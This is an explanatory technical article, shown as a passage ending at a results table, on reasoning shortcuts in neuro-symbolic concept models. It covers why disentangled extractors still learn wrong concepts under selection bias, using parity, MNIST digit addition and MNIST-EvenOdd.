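# Disentanglement under selection bias: why separated factors can still carry the wrong concepts

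## Concepts, disentanglement and selection bias

A machine-learning model is disentangled when each concept it has learned depends on only one property of the data. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023) found that disentanglement was enough to recover the intended concepts on two small tasks whose training data included every combination of properties. In another task, models had to add two handwritten digits after training on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs. Disentangled models scored between 85 and 99 out of 100 on the sums but below 1 on the digits themselves.

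### From image to label

A concept-based model makes a prediction in two steps. A neural network, the concept extractor, turns an input such as a photograph into values for a handful of named properties, the learned concepts. A rule then turns those values into a label. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, people write the rule in advance as logic or arithmetic. A concept bottleneck model learns the rule from data as well. Both designs are appealing because a person can inspect the concepts behind a prediction and reuse the extractor with a different rule.

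Take a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A version of this example runs through the overview by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*. Suppose the extractor looks at a dashcam frame and gives a red light probability 0.9 and a pedestrian probability 0.2. A probabilistic predictor then adds up every combination of concepts that leads to a given label:

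p(y | x) = Σ_c p(y | c) · p(c | x)

Here x is the image, c a combination of concept values and y the label. Many predictors treat the concepts as independent of one another within an image, because the sum then takes less computation. Suppose the extractor gives a red light a probability of 0.9 and a pedestrian 0.2. The probability that neither is present is then 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so "stop" gets 0.92. Training adjusts the extractor to raise the probability of the correct label, but doesn't evaluate the two concept probabilities separately. If the two probabilities are swapped, "stop" still gets 0.92.

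Concept supervision, which means training on examples with annotated concepts as well as labels, would catch the exchange. Most training sets lack these annotations because marking every property in every image by hand is expensive. A flexible extractor may also fit the annotated combinations and get the others wrong, so in the worst case the annotators have to cover every combination. BDD-OIA, a public dataset of driving scenes, describes each scene with 21 yes-or-no concepts, which in principle allows about two million combinations. Large pre-trained models could annotate the images instead, although the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues cites tests from 2025 in which such models got basic visual concepts wrong.

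### Concept maps and reasoning shortcuts

To judge the concepts one has to keep two lists apart. The ground-truth concepts, or factors, are the properties that really generated the input: there was a pedestrian, the light was green. The learned concepts are the values the model assigns to those properties. The concept map, written α, connects the two. It takes each combination g of ground-truth concepts to the combination c that the model reports for it. (If the model's answers vary between images with the same g, α(g) is the average of its outputs.)

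A model has the intended concepts when α is the identity, meaning α(g) = g for every combination g. The name of each concept then matches what the concept detects.

In the car example, each combination is a pair with the pedestrian first, so (1,0) means a pedestrian and no red light. The rule maps (0,0) to "go" and the other three combinations to "stop". A concept map gets every label right as long as it maps (0,0) to itself and each "stop" combination to some "stop" combination. There are 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 such maps, including the identity. One of the other 26 maps sends all three "stop" combinations to (0,1), so the model predicts a red light and no pedestrian whenever it should stop. Another swaps the two concepts.

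Each of those 26 is a reasoning shortcut, meaning a concept map other than the intended one that still gives the best possible fit to the training labels. With β for the rule, the condition is β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support, which is the set of concept combinations that occur in the training data. The 2023 analysis turns this condition into a formula that counts the shortcuts of a task. The definition requires the best possible fit in order to exclude undertrained models, which also have bad concepts but can improve with more training or more examples. A model with a reasoning shortcut cannot do any better on its training objective. In the car example the support is already complete, so more images of the same four kinds of scene would change nothing.

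The term comes from *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning*, in which Marconato, Bontempo and colleagues (2023) proved that a predictor reaches maximum likelihood exactly when its concepts satisfy the rule on every training example. The true concepts always satisfy it, but other concepts may too.

A later paper, *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), examines whether a given set of constraints admits exactly one map. A task has a shortcut if exchanging two concept values preserves the labels, but it can also have one when no such exchange does. The paper constructs a task where a longer rotation of the values preserves the labels even though no exchange of two values does.

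### Two meanings of disentanglement

The 2023 finding concerns the extractor. Write G for the ground-truth concepts and C for the learned ones. An extractor is disentangled if

p(C | G) = p(C₁ | G₁) · p(C₂ | G₂) · … · p(C_k | G_k)

so that each learned concept responds to the factor of the same name and ignores the rest. The concept map then splits into one small map per concept. The formula pairs the concepts by name, which excludes the outright swap of pedestrians and red lights even though each learned concept would still depend on only one factor.

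This restriction is severe. Without it, the car's extractor could realise any of 4⁴ = 256 deterministic maps from four combinations to four combinations. With it, the pedestrian detector has four options (report the truth, report the opposite, always say yes, always say no) and so does the red-light detector, which leaves 16. Now go through the training data:

- An empty road with no red light has the label "go", so both detectors must stay off when their object is absent.
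- A pedestrian with no red light has the label "stop". The red-light detector is off, so the pedestrian detector has to come on.
- A red light with no pedestrian forces the red-light detector on in the same way.

Only the identity is left. Disentanglement has removed all 26 shortcuts without a single concept annotation.

Engineers usually get a disentangled extractor by processing the objects in the input separately. If the objects are of the same kind, such as two digits, they can use a shared extractor, a single network that applies the same map to each object. In a street scene, the pedestrian and the traffic light are in one picture and must first be cut out.

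The word also has an older statistical use, for models whose internal variables, or latents, are independent of one another. For two latents this means p(z₁, z₂) = p(z₁) · p(z₂), which describes how often values occur together across the whole dataset. If pedestrians appear in 20 per cent of frames and red lights in 50 per cent, independence requires both to appear together in 10 per cent. Pedestrians tend to cross when the cars have a red light, so the real figure might be 20 per cent. A perfect extractor would then also report both in 20 per cent of frames, so its outputs would not be independent, even though it is disentangled in the sense of the 2023 paper. A training method that requires independent latents would make this extractor's outputs wrong for some frames.

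In research on parity, digit sums, coloured shapes, driving scenes and concept bottleneck models, "disentanglement" generally refers to the disentangled extractor. It can also refer to independent latents, as in research on image models trained on correlated factors. Both differ from the assumption behind the 0.92 above, that concepts are independent within one image. That assumption simplifies the arithmetic but does not stop the red-light detector from responding to pedestrians.

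### Combinations that never occur, and combinations that are rare

Selection bias here means sampling that leaves some concept combinations out of the training data or makes them rare. Missing and rare combinations need separate treatment because only missing ones change the support. The following table shows invented shares of training images for a camera that has never recorded a pedestrian without a red light.

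| Missing combination | No red light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| **No pedestrian** | 50% | 30% |
| **Pedestrian** | 0% | 20% |

The disentangled argument no longer works for the pedestrian detector. The empty road still forces both detectors to stay off when their objects are absent, and the red light without a pedestrian still forces the red-light detector on. But the step that forced the pedestrian detector on relied on the cell with a pedestrian and no red light, which is now empty. The red light alone accounts for every "stop" label, so a pedestrian detector that never comes on fits all the training labels, and the extractor is still perfectly disentangled. If someone then steps into the road with no red light showing, both detectors stay off and the car goes.

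Which combination is missing matters as much as how many are missing. If the empty cell were the one with both a pedestrian and a red light, each object would still appear alone and would still have to trigger its own detector. The identity would again be the only disentangled map that fits.

The continual-learning paper by Marconato and colleagues gives a similar example with colours. A model must decide whether two objects have the same colour. The first task contains only grey and red objects, and the second only green and blue ones. No image contains colours from both tasks, so the model can represent the four colours with two concepts and still answer both tasks correctly. It would then make mistakes when comparing objects across the two groups.

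Now let the missing combination occur in one image out of a hundred.

| Rare combination | No red light | Red light |
|---|---|---|
| **No pedestrian** | 49% | 30% |
| **Pedestrian** | 1% | 20% |

All four combinations are in the support, and the pedestrian detector that never comes on gets 1 per cent of the labels wrong. By the definition, it is no longer a reasoning shortcut, since a better fit exists. But a model with this detector still has 99 per cent label accuracy while missing every pedestrian, and a developer who watches only label accuracy could well stop there. A small sample may also leave out the rare combination. There is about a 13 per cent chance that 200 images drawn at random from this distribution contain no such scene, in which case the combination is missing after all. The theory of reasoning shortcuts mostly assumes unlimited data and an exact optimum, which make "rare"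 clearly different from "never", but real training runs have neither.

The rule that determines the labels can also make some of them rare. Tsamoura and colleagues (2025), whose work is summarised in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues, studied a task in which the label is the larger of two digits. The label 0 identifies both digits, because only a pair of zeros produces it. But even when all digits are equally common, that label occurs in only 1 pair out of 100, while the label 9 occurs in 19, and the model learns nines more easily than zeros. If the training set instead contains every label equally often, zeros become easier to learn.

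### How this differs from reading the background

In machine learning, "shortcut" usually means that a classifier relies on the wrong evidence, such as the grass behind an animal, the watermark on a photograph, or the text printed on an X-ray. A model with a reasoning shortcut may use the right evidence, the person in the road, and apply the right rule, but assign the person to the concept "red light".

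The remedies therefore differ. New photographs of the same animals against other backgrounds break the link between grass and the label, but the car's 26 shortcuts remain even when the training set contains every combination.

The distinction is not sharp, though, because selective sampling can produce both kinds. The pedestrian detector that never activates is partly an example of each, since the car has learned to stop for people by relying on the traffic light.

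### Why wrong concepts matter when the labels are right

A reasoning shortcut does no harm if the only goal is accurate labels that obey the rule on inputs like those in training, as the 2026 overview acknowledges. But people build concept-based models to read the concepts and reuse them.

Interpreting the learned concepts is the first thing to go wrong. Suppose the car stops for a pedestrian and an engineer asks why, but the model's explanation is a red light that isn't there. Because the decision was correct, there is no error to prompt the engineer to check the explanation.

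Reusing the extractor in another system is more dangerous. In a 2023 illustration by Marconato and colleagues, an autonomous ambulance uses the car's extractor with an added rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency. The extractor reports pedestrians as red lights, which caused no errors in ordinary traffic because both meant "stop". In an emergency, the ambulance mistakes a pedestrian in its path for a red light and drives on. The problem has persisted. *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (2026) opens with the same confusion of pedestrians and red lights, and *Soft Ontology Priors over Latent Concept Posteriors for Weakly Supervised Neuro-Symbolic Learning* (2026) still starts from predictors that reach near-perfect label accuracy with shortcut concepts.

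Formal verification might not catch the ambulance's error. Verification tools can check a property such as "the vehicle always stops when there is a pedestrian", but they need a definition of "pedestrian", which in neuro-symbolic verification comes from a trained extractor. If that is the ambulance's own extractor, the pedestrian concept never activates, so the property holds vacuously for every input.

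## Three-bit parity and complete digit addition: where disentanglement is enough

In theory, disentanglement removed all 26 of the car's shortcuts. In 2023, Marconato and colleagues tested it on trained models. Two of their tasks, finding the parity of three bits and adding two handwritten digits, had complete training data. On these tasks, almost every accurate model trained without disentanglement had learned the wrong concepts, but no disentangled model had.

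### Three ways to train with a rule

The experiments covered three neuro-symbolic predictors, which bring the rule into training in different ways.

DeepProbLog, a programming language that Robin Manhaeve and colleagues introduced in 2018, computes label probabilities with the same sum as the car example. Each extra yes-or-no concept doubles the number of combinations, so DeepProbLog first rewrites the rule as a circuit that can often compute the sum with far less work.

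Semantic Loss turns that sum into a penalty. If y is the correct label, the penalty is

−log Σ p(c | x), summed over the combinations c with β(c) = y

It reaches zero when the extractor puts all its probability on combinations that fit the label. In the 2023 experiments, another small network produced the label from the extractor's outputs, and the rule was not used after training.

Logic Tensor Networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true. "A or B" becomes a + b − ab, where a and b are the truth values of A and B, between 0 and 1. The whole rule becomes a formula that scores how well the concepts agree with the correct label, and training pushes the score towards 1. To predict a label, the model takes the most probable concepts and picks the label that best satisfies the rule.

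These three methods can treat uncertain concepts differently, but each reduces to ordinary logic when the extractor puts all its probability on one combination of concepts. Marconato and colleagues showed that a concept map that gets every label right is then a best possible fit for all three methods. A single count of such maps therefore applies to all of them.

### Counting the maps that fit

The count goes through every concept map α that the extractor could realise and adds 1 for each map that gets all the labels right:

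N = Σ_α 1{β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the support}

The expression in braces equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The identity always satisfies the condition, so N is at least 1 and the number of shortcuts is N − 1.

The formula assumes that the concepts can be recovered from the input. Images may also vary in style, such as handwriting, but two different concept combinations may never produce the same image. A pedestrian hidden behind a van would violate this assumption. The formula also assumes that each combination has exactly one label, that the model's list of concepts and values matches the real one, and that "best fit" means best on unlimited data.

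The sum also covers only deterministic maps, which always give the same combination for the same g. A trained network might spread its probability over several combinations. A theorem in the 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues shows that if no deterministic shortcut exists, any model with the best possible label fit recovers the true concepts. This holds provided that mixing two concept combinations with different labels never increases the model's confidence in a label. DeepProbLog, Semantic Loss, and Logic Tensor Networks with standard fuzzy operators meet that condition. An N of 1 therefore also rules out shortcuts that spread probability over several combinations.

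The formula depends on which combinations occur, not on how often. N can fall if new combinations enter the support or if the architecture rules out some candidate maps, as disentanglement does.

If every combination occurs and the extractor can realise any map, the sum has a simple closed form, which Marconato, Teso and Passerini (2023) derived in *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning Shortcuts*, a short paper that preceded the main analysis. If n_y combinations share the label y, each can map to any of them without changing the label. This gives n_y to the power n_y possibilities, and N is the product of these numbers over all labels. For the car this is 1¹ × 3³ = 27, as before. The product equals 1 only if every label belongs to a single combination, in which case the label already determines the concepts.

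### Parity of three bits

The label in the parity task is 1 if an odd number of the three bits are ones, and 0 otherwise. Four of the eight combinations have label 0 (000, 011, 101 and 110) and the other four have label 1. An unrestricted extractor can therefore fit the labels in

4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536

ways. One of the shortcuts reports 000 for every even combination and 001 for every odd one. Its parity is always right, although two of its three learned bits never change.

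Other remedies reduce this number slowly. A decoder that has to rebuild the input from the concepts prevents two combinations from sharing an output, but still leaves 4! × 4! = 576 maps. In the short paper's test, DeepProbLog models learned shortcuts both with and without such a decoder. By that paper's formulas, annotators would have to label all eight combinations to get down to one map, or six if the model also has the decoder. With that much annotation, the parity labels contribute very little. Marconato and colleagues suggested trying disentanglement next.

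Now give the model a shared extractor. Write α(0) and α(1) for the values it reports for a single bit, and ⊕ for parity. The first of the following lines comes from the combination 000 and the second from 001:

α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(0) = 0
α(0) ⊕ α(0) ⊕ α(1) = 1

Two equal bits cancel, so the equations reduce to α(0) = 0 and α(1) = 1. Therefore α must be the identity, and two of the eight combinations are enough to show this.

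However, a disentangled extractor can use a separate map for each bit, α₁, α₂ and α₃, instead of a shared one. Changing one input bit always changes the label, so none of these maps can be constant. Each must either leave its bit unchanged or flip it. One or three flips would reverse the parity, but two would preserve it. That leaves four solutions: flip nothing, flip bits 1 and 2, flip bits 1 and 3, or flip bits 2 and 3. For example, flipping bits 1 and 2 turns 100 into 010, which has the same parity but two wrong bits.

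Strict disentanglement therefore reduces the 65,536 maps to four, three of which are shortcuts. Sharing a single map across the bits removes those three, because a shared map that flips one bit flips all three, which changes the parity. This works only because the number of bits is odd, since flipping every bit preserves parity when there are two or four.

### Adding two digits when every pair occurs

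The addition task uses images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The model sees two digits and learns from their sum, with all 100 pairs in the training set. Only one pair adds up to 0, but ten add up to 9. The closed form gives

N = (1¹ × 2² × … × 9⁹)² × 10¹⁰ ≈ 4.7 × 10⁷⁸

maps that get every sum right. Some are close to the truth, such as the one that reports the left digit as the right digit and vice versa. Others barely use the digits. A model could report the sum itself and a zero whenever the sum is at most 9, and a nine plus the remainder otherwise.

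A shared extractor again leaves one possibility. A pair of equal digits c and c has the sum 2c, which means that

α(c) + α(c) = 2c

and therefore α(c) = c. The ten equal pairs fix all ten digits, and the other 90 pairs are not needed.

For digit addition, unlike parity, disentanglement is enough when every pair is present, even if the left and right digits have separate maps. Only 0 + 0 makes 0, so both maps must send zero to 0. Then the sum of any digit and zero determines what that digit maps to. This takes 19 pairs instead of ten.

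### What the trained models did

For each predictor, Marconato and colleagues trained models from different random starting points until 30 reached a likelihood of at least 0.95, which excluded undertrained models. They then counted how many of the 30 had learned a shortcut.

| Models with a shortcut | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 100% | 100% | 100% |
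| Parity, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Digit addition | 96.7% | 82.9% | 100% |
| Digit addition, disentangled | 0% | 0% | 0% |

(No whole number of models out of 30 gives 82.9 per cent. 29 out of 35 would, so that group was probably a little larger.)

This is a very clean result. Finding no failures in 30 would, on its own, be consistent with a failure rate of up to about 10 per cent, but the algebra also shows that a perfectly fitted model has no shortcut to learn here.

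In the parity test, the extractor received the bits themselves, so the easiest solution was to copy them, but none of the unrestricted models did. The addition models had to read real handwriting, with 42,000 training examples, yet some of them found the right digits without any help, including one of the 30 DeepProbLog models. If training chose among the 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ maps at random, this would almost certainly not have happened. The number of maps therefore shows whether shortcuts exist, but very little about how likely a given network is to learn one. A plausible reason for the exceptions is that the unrestricted network was convolutional. It applied the same filters to both digits before its last layer, which already pushes it towards treating them alike.

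The two networks differed in more than disentanglement. The unrestricted digit network took both images as one wide picture and used 32, 64 and 128 filters in its three convolutional layers. The disentangled network processed one digit at a time and used twice as many filters. The extra filters seem unlikely to have caused the drop to zero, since a larger network is normally better at fitting strange maps.

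Weight sharing is a more serious confounder. For addition, the paper's appendix states that one single-digit network processed both images. For parity, the paper describes the disentangled extractor only as a linear layer with a weight ω and a bias b, but its proof uses the same α for all three bits, which suggests that they share one layer.

The results also support this. Suppose each bit had its own layer, with random starting weights symmetric around zero. Reversing the signs of the weight and bias for any two bits leaves every label unchanged, so training DeepProbLog should reach each of the four solutions equally often. About three quarters of the models would learn a shortcut. The chance of 30 models in a row avoiding one would be 1 in 4³⁰, or roughly one in a billion billion.

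So the parity result is evidence for disentanglement combined with a shared extractor, not for disentanglement alone. This matters for concepts that cannot share an extractor, such as a pedestrian and a red light. For them, whether disentanglement is enough depends on the rule. The car's rule allowed only the identity mapping even with two separate detectors, but parity with separate extractors also allows flips that cancel out.

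### When some labels are still wrong

The counting argument assumes a perfect fit, which no trained network quite achieves. Wang, Tsamoura and Roth (2023), in *On Learning Latent Models with Multi-Instance Weak Supervision*, worked out how many concept errors a model can make while making only a small number of label errors. In their basic setting, each training example contains k objects drawn independently from the same distribution, one classifier is applied to all of them, and the rule is known.

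Their guarantee needs a condition on the rule that the 2026 overview calls k-unambiguity. (The original paper writes M for the number of objects and calls it M-unambiguity.) If all k objects have the same value, the label must reveal which value it is:

β(v, …, v) ≠ β(w, …, w) whenever v ≠ w

Sums satisfy this, because k copies of 3 and k copies of 4 never add up to the same number. Three-bit parity satisfies it too, since 000 has label 0 and 111 has label 1.

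Two-bit parity is the standard example of a rule that fails, because 00 and 11 both have label 0. A shared extractor for this task can output every bit correctly or flip every bit, and the predicted labels are all correct either way.

Wang and colleagues proved that the condition is necessary as well as sufficient for the guarantee to hold for every possible distribution of objects. To prove necessity, they used the worst case, a distribution in which every image is the same. If the classifier gets that image's concepts wrong but the rule still gives the correct label, the label error is 0 and the concept error is 100 per cent.

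The bound itself takes only a few steps. Let E(v, w) be the probability that a randomly drawn object has value v and the classifier reports w. Because the objects are independent, all k of them suffer this same mistake with probability E(v, w)ᵏ. By k-unambiguity the label is then wrong. The label error must therefore be at least the sum of E(v, w)ᵏ over all the possible mistakes. With m values there are m(m − 1) kinds of mistake, and for a given total error the sum is smallest when the mistakes are spread evenly among them. Rearranging gives

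concept error ≤ [(m(m − 1))ᵏ⁻¹ × label error]^(1/k)

For two digits, the right-hand side is √(90 × label error), which is a weak bound. If a model gets 1 per cent of its sums wrong, the bound allows up to 95 per cent of its digits to be wrong. With one wrong sum in 10,000, it still allows up to 9.5 per cent.

However, sums also have the property that changing any single digit changes the total. If r is the share of digits that the classifier gets wrong, the first digit is wrong and the second right with probability r(1 − r), and every such pair has the wrong sum. With 1 per cent of the sums wrong, r(1 − r) can be at most 0.01, so r is either below about 1 per cent or above about 99 per cent. The weak bound of 95 per cent excludes the upper range, so a model with 99 per cent of its sums right must also have about 99 per cent of its digits right.

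The same calculation shows what goes wrong with two-bit parity. Changing one bit also changes the label there, so accurate labels again mean that r is close to 0 or close to 1. But without k-unambiguity, nothing rules out r close to 1, which is the case for the model that flips every bit.

The paper uses the same inequalities to derive how many training examples guarantee a concept error below ε. With k-unambiguity alone, this number grows roughly like 1/εᵏ. If changing one object always changes the label too, it improves to roughly 1/ε once ε is small. When Wang and colleagues trained models on weighted sums of digits with known weights, the results were better than the general bound suggests, with digit accuracy above 98 per cent even for sums of ten digits.

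Separate classifiers need one more assumption. If the left image in an addition task is always a 1 and the right image always a 7, the left classifier can report 7 and the right classifier 1, and the sum of 8 is still correct every time. Wang and colleagues exclude this by requiring that no classifier be completely wrong, which a small annotated sample can establish. This requirement would also rule out the paired flips in three-bit parity, because a flipped bit is wrong every time. A few annotated bits could therefore replace the shared extractor, with far less annotation than the eight combinations that an unrestricted extractor requires.

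All of these bounds depend on the two images being drawn independently from the same pool. With independent draws, every digit that occurs will eventually be paired with itself, and these equal pairs fix a shared digit map on their own. A training set built from selected pairs may contain no equal pairs.

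## Digit addition with missing pairs: where disentanglement is not enough

MNIST-EvenOdd is a training set of this kind. Marconato and colleagues made it for the 2023 study by keeping only 16 of the 100 digit pairs, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. Every model they trained on it was disentangled and used the shared extractor, which had avoided shortcuts in every run on the complete task. On MNIST-EvenOdd, the extractor never produced the right digits without further help.

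### Sixteen pairs, three sums

The 16 pairs come from eight sums, each in both orders:

| Even digits | Odd digits |
|---|---|
| 0 + 6 = 6 | 1 + 5 = 6 |
| 2 + 8 = 10 | 3 + 7 = 10 |
| 4 + 6 = 10 | 1 + 9 = 10 |
| 4 + 8 = 12 | 3 + 9 = 12 |

The training set contains all ten digits the model must recognise, but no pair mixes an even digit with an odd one, no digit is paired with itself, and the only labels are 6, 10 and 12.

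The training set has 6,720 examples, an average of 420 per pair, which matches the complete task's 42,000 examples for 100 pairs. There are fewer images of each digit than in the complete task, but some of the models described below still reached a concept F1 above 98 on the same data, so the smaller number of images isn't the obstacle.

The pairs were selected deliberately. An easier version of the task appeared in the continual-learning paper, which had already noted that even and odd digits could trade places without changing the sums. The experiment therefore shows that disentanglement can fail when pairs are missing, but not how often it would fail with randomly selected pairs. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) later included the task in rsbench, a collection of tests for concept quality, as a case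 where processing the digits separately cannot rule out shortcuts.

### Solving the equations

To get every label right, the shared map α has to satisfy all eight equations, such as α(0) + α(6) = 6. Without the pairs of equal digits, the even digits and the odd digits each have five unknowns but only four equations.

Call the name that the model gives to a six t, so that t = α(6). The other even digits follow one after another:

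α(0) = 6 − t, because 0 + 6 = 6
α(4) = 10 − t, because 4 + 6 = 10
α(8) = 12 − (10 − t) = 2 + t, because 4 + 8 = 12
α(2) = 10 − (2 + t) = 8 − t, because 2 + 8 = 10

Every value has to be a digit from 0 to 9. Since 10 − t can't exceed 9, t is at least 1, and since 6 − t can't be negative, t is at most 6. The other two values then stay in range as well. That leaves six maps for the even digits:

| t | 0 becomes | 2 becomes | 4 becomes | 6 becomes | 8 becomes |
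|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| 6 (correct) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |

The odd side works the same way. With u = α(1), the equations give α(3) = 2 + u, α(5) = 6 − u, α(7) = 8 − u and α(9) = 10 − u, and u also runs from 1 to 6:

| u | 1 becomes | 3 becomes | 5 becomes | 7 becomes | 9 becomes |
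|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| 6 | 6 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

All these maps work because every training pair combines a small digit (0 to 4) with a large one (5 to 9). If a model raises all the small even digits by 3 and lowers all the large even digits by 3, the sum of every even pair stays the same. The odd digits can shift by a different amount because they are never paired with even ones.

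Any row of the first table can go with any row of the second, so 6 × 6 = 36 maps fit all the labels. Within a row, either all five digits are right or all five are wrong. So one map is entirely correct, ten are correct on only the evens or only the odds (five each), and 25 are wrong on every digit.

The appendix to the 2023 paper gives a different count, 7 × 7 = 49. Marconato and colleagues started from α(2) + α(8) = 10 and ruled out 0, 1 and 3 from the ten possible values for α(8). But α(8) = 3 is the row with t = 1, which satisfies all four even equations (5 + 1, 7 + 3, 9 + 1 and 9 + 3). They should also have ruled out 2, which would require α(4) = 10, and 9, which would require α(0) = −1. Excluding 0, 1, 2 and 9 leaves six values. The error doesn't affect the experiments, but it shows how easily a hand count goes wrong even on a small task. rsbench includes a program, countrss, that turns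 the conditions into a logical formula and counts the maps automatically.

Disentanglement still removes nearly all the wrong maps. An extractor that processed both digits together could assign each training pair to any pair of digits with the same sum. There are seven such pairs for a sum of 6, nine for 10 and seven for 12, so there are 7⁸ × 9⁸, or about 250 trillion, ways to fit the 16 training pairs. A shared extractor reduces this to 36. With separate networks for the left and right digits, 6⁴ = 1,296 maps would fit, because each order of a sum would be a separate equation.

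### Three names for ten digits

The map with t = 3 and u = 3 is worth writing out:

- 0, 1, 5 and 6 become 3
- 2, 3, 7 and 8 become 5
- 4 and 9 become 7

It uses only three names and gives every digit a wrong one. All eight sums are still correct: 0 + 6 and 1 + 5 become 3 + 3, 2 + 8 and 3 + 7 become 5 + 5, 4 + 6 becomes 7 + 3, 1 + 9 becomes 3 + 7, 4 + 8 becomes 7 + 5, and 3 + 9 becomes 5 + 7.

No map can use fewer than three names. Two names a and b can produce only the sums 2a, a + b and 2b, which are evenly spaced, and 6, 10 and 12 are not. Only two of the 36 maps use exactly three names, this one and the one with t = 4 and u = 4, which uses 2, 4 and 6.

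The trained models behaved much like this. These are the averages over ten runs without any remedy except disentanglement:

| | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label F1 | 85.1 | 99.3 | 98.1 |
| Concept F1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Marconato and colleagues also published confusion matrices, which show how often each true digit receives each name, for each method's run with the best label score. The DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Network models both used only three digits. The Semantic Loss model's labels were nearly perfect, although its digits did not always add up to the right sum. This is possible because the label comes from the small extra network and not from the rule.

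These scores suggest that training doesn't reach the 36 maps at random. A map with one side right would have a concept F1 of roughly 33 to 50, so an average below 1 over ten runs means that no run learned one. If each of the 20 DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Network runs had reached a map at random, the chance that all of them would get both sides wrong is (25/36)²⁰, or about 1 in 1,500. The runs with the best labels also used the fewest possible names. The 2026 overview by Marconato and colleagues describes this kind of collapse onto a few concept values as common in practice. One likely reason is that a network has to learn fewer distinctions between images to use three names than ten.

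All 36 maps get every sum right, but DeepProbLog's label score averaged 85.1. Some of its runs must therefore have produced badly fitted models with shortcut-like concepts, not reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense. The Logic Tensor Network result is the cleaner example because its labels were almost all correct.

The wrong maps fail on many pairs outside the training set. With t = 3 and u = 3, the digits in 1 + 2 become 3 and 5, and the model answers 8. This map gives the right sum for 24 of the 100 pairs: the 16 training pairs and eight others that happen to combine the same shifts. A map with one side right gives 37 correct sums. The best wrong maps, which shift odd and even digits by the same amount, give 50. A test on all 100 pairs would therefore expose all 35 shortcuts without any digit annotations, while a test on only the training pairs would miss them. For this reason, rsbench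 supplies ready-made test data with unseen combinations.

### What the remedies should do on paper

Marconato and colleagues added three remedies to the disentangled models, separately and in every combination. The algebra predicts what each should achieve.

The first is reconstruction, which adds a decoder, as in the parity test, and extra variables for handwriting style. If a six and a zero are both assigned the concept 3, the concept doesn't determine which digit the decoder should draw. So ideally, reconstruction requires a different concept for each digit.

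Suppose the ten digits must have ten distinct names. In the even table only the rows t = 1 and t = 6 use five different names, and in the odd table only u = 1 and u = 6 do. The row t = 1 uses the odd names 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9, which are also the names in the row u = 1, so these two can't go together. The rows t = 6 and u = 6 clash in the same way over the even names. Two maps are left. One is the correct map, with t = 6 and u = 1. The other, with t = 1 and u = 6, is a full swap of even and odd:

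0 ↔ 5, 1 ↔ 6, 2 ↔ 7, 3 ↔ 8, 4 ↔ 9

The swap adds five to each digit from 0 to 4 and subtracts five from each digit from 5 to 9. A decoder can still reconstruct the images perfectly by learning to draw a zero whenever the concept is 5. A measure of collapse in rsbench also fails to detect the swap. It is the share of available names that the model never uses, so the swap scores 0, the same as the correct mapping, while the map that uses only three of the ten names scores 0.7.

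The reconstruction guarantee in the 2023 paper is slightly weaker than this. It requires different names only for different *pairs* of digits, and the decoder in the experiment received the concepts of both digits together. Two digits can therefore share a name if their partners distinguish them. For example, the map with t = 2 and u = 1 turns both 0 and 8 into 4, but the pairs 0, 6 and 4, 8 become 4, 2 and 8, 4, which a decoder can distinguish. Under this condition, four of the 36 maps remain instead of two: the truth, the full swap, this map, and the one with t = 1 and u = 2.

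Reconstruction also depends on the style variables carrying only style, which the theory assumes. If the network instead stores the digit's identity in them, the decoder can draw the right digit whatever the concept's value, and the penalty has no effect on the names.

The second remedy, the entropy penalty, encourages the model to use all ten names equally often. It has the form

1 − (1/k) Σ H(p(Cᵢ))

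where k is the number of concepts, here two, p(Cᵢ) is how often the model uses each name over the data, and H is the Shannon entropy, scaled so that it equals 1 when all names are equally common. It needs no annotations, and earlier work on DeepProbLog had found that it improved the concepts.

The true digits don't quite bring this penalty to zero either. The digits 0, 2, 5 and 7 each appear in one sum and the others in two, so if all pairs are equally common, the correct map has a penalty of about 0.02. The three-name map has a penalty of 0.53. Any map with nine names or fewer has a penalty of at least 0.046, so the two maps with ten names have the lowest penalty of the 36. In theory, the entropy penalty therefore leads to the same two candidates, the truth and the full swap, and can't distinguish between them.

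The third remedy, concept supervision, can eliminate all 35 wrong maps. Marconato and colleagues annotated only the digits 4 and 9. If α(4) = 4, then 10 − t = 4, so t = 6. If α(9) = 9, then 10 − u = 9, so u = 1. These two values fix the even and odd sides of the map. Annotating any one even digit and any one odd digit would be enough.

By the algebra, then, supervision alone solves the problem, and adding the other remedies to it would be redundant.

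### What happened in training

The table gives label F1 followed by concept F1, again averaged over ten runs.

| Remedy added to disentanglement | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Reconstruction | 79.8 / 0.1 | 99.5 / 0.1 | 76.3 / 0.0 |
| Entropy | 98.1 / 0.1 | 99.4 / 0.1 | 81.9 / 53.9 |
| Supervision of 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
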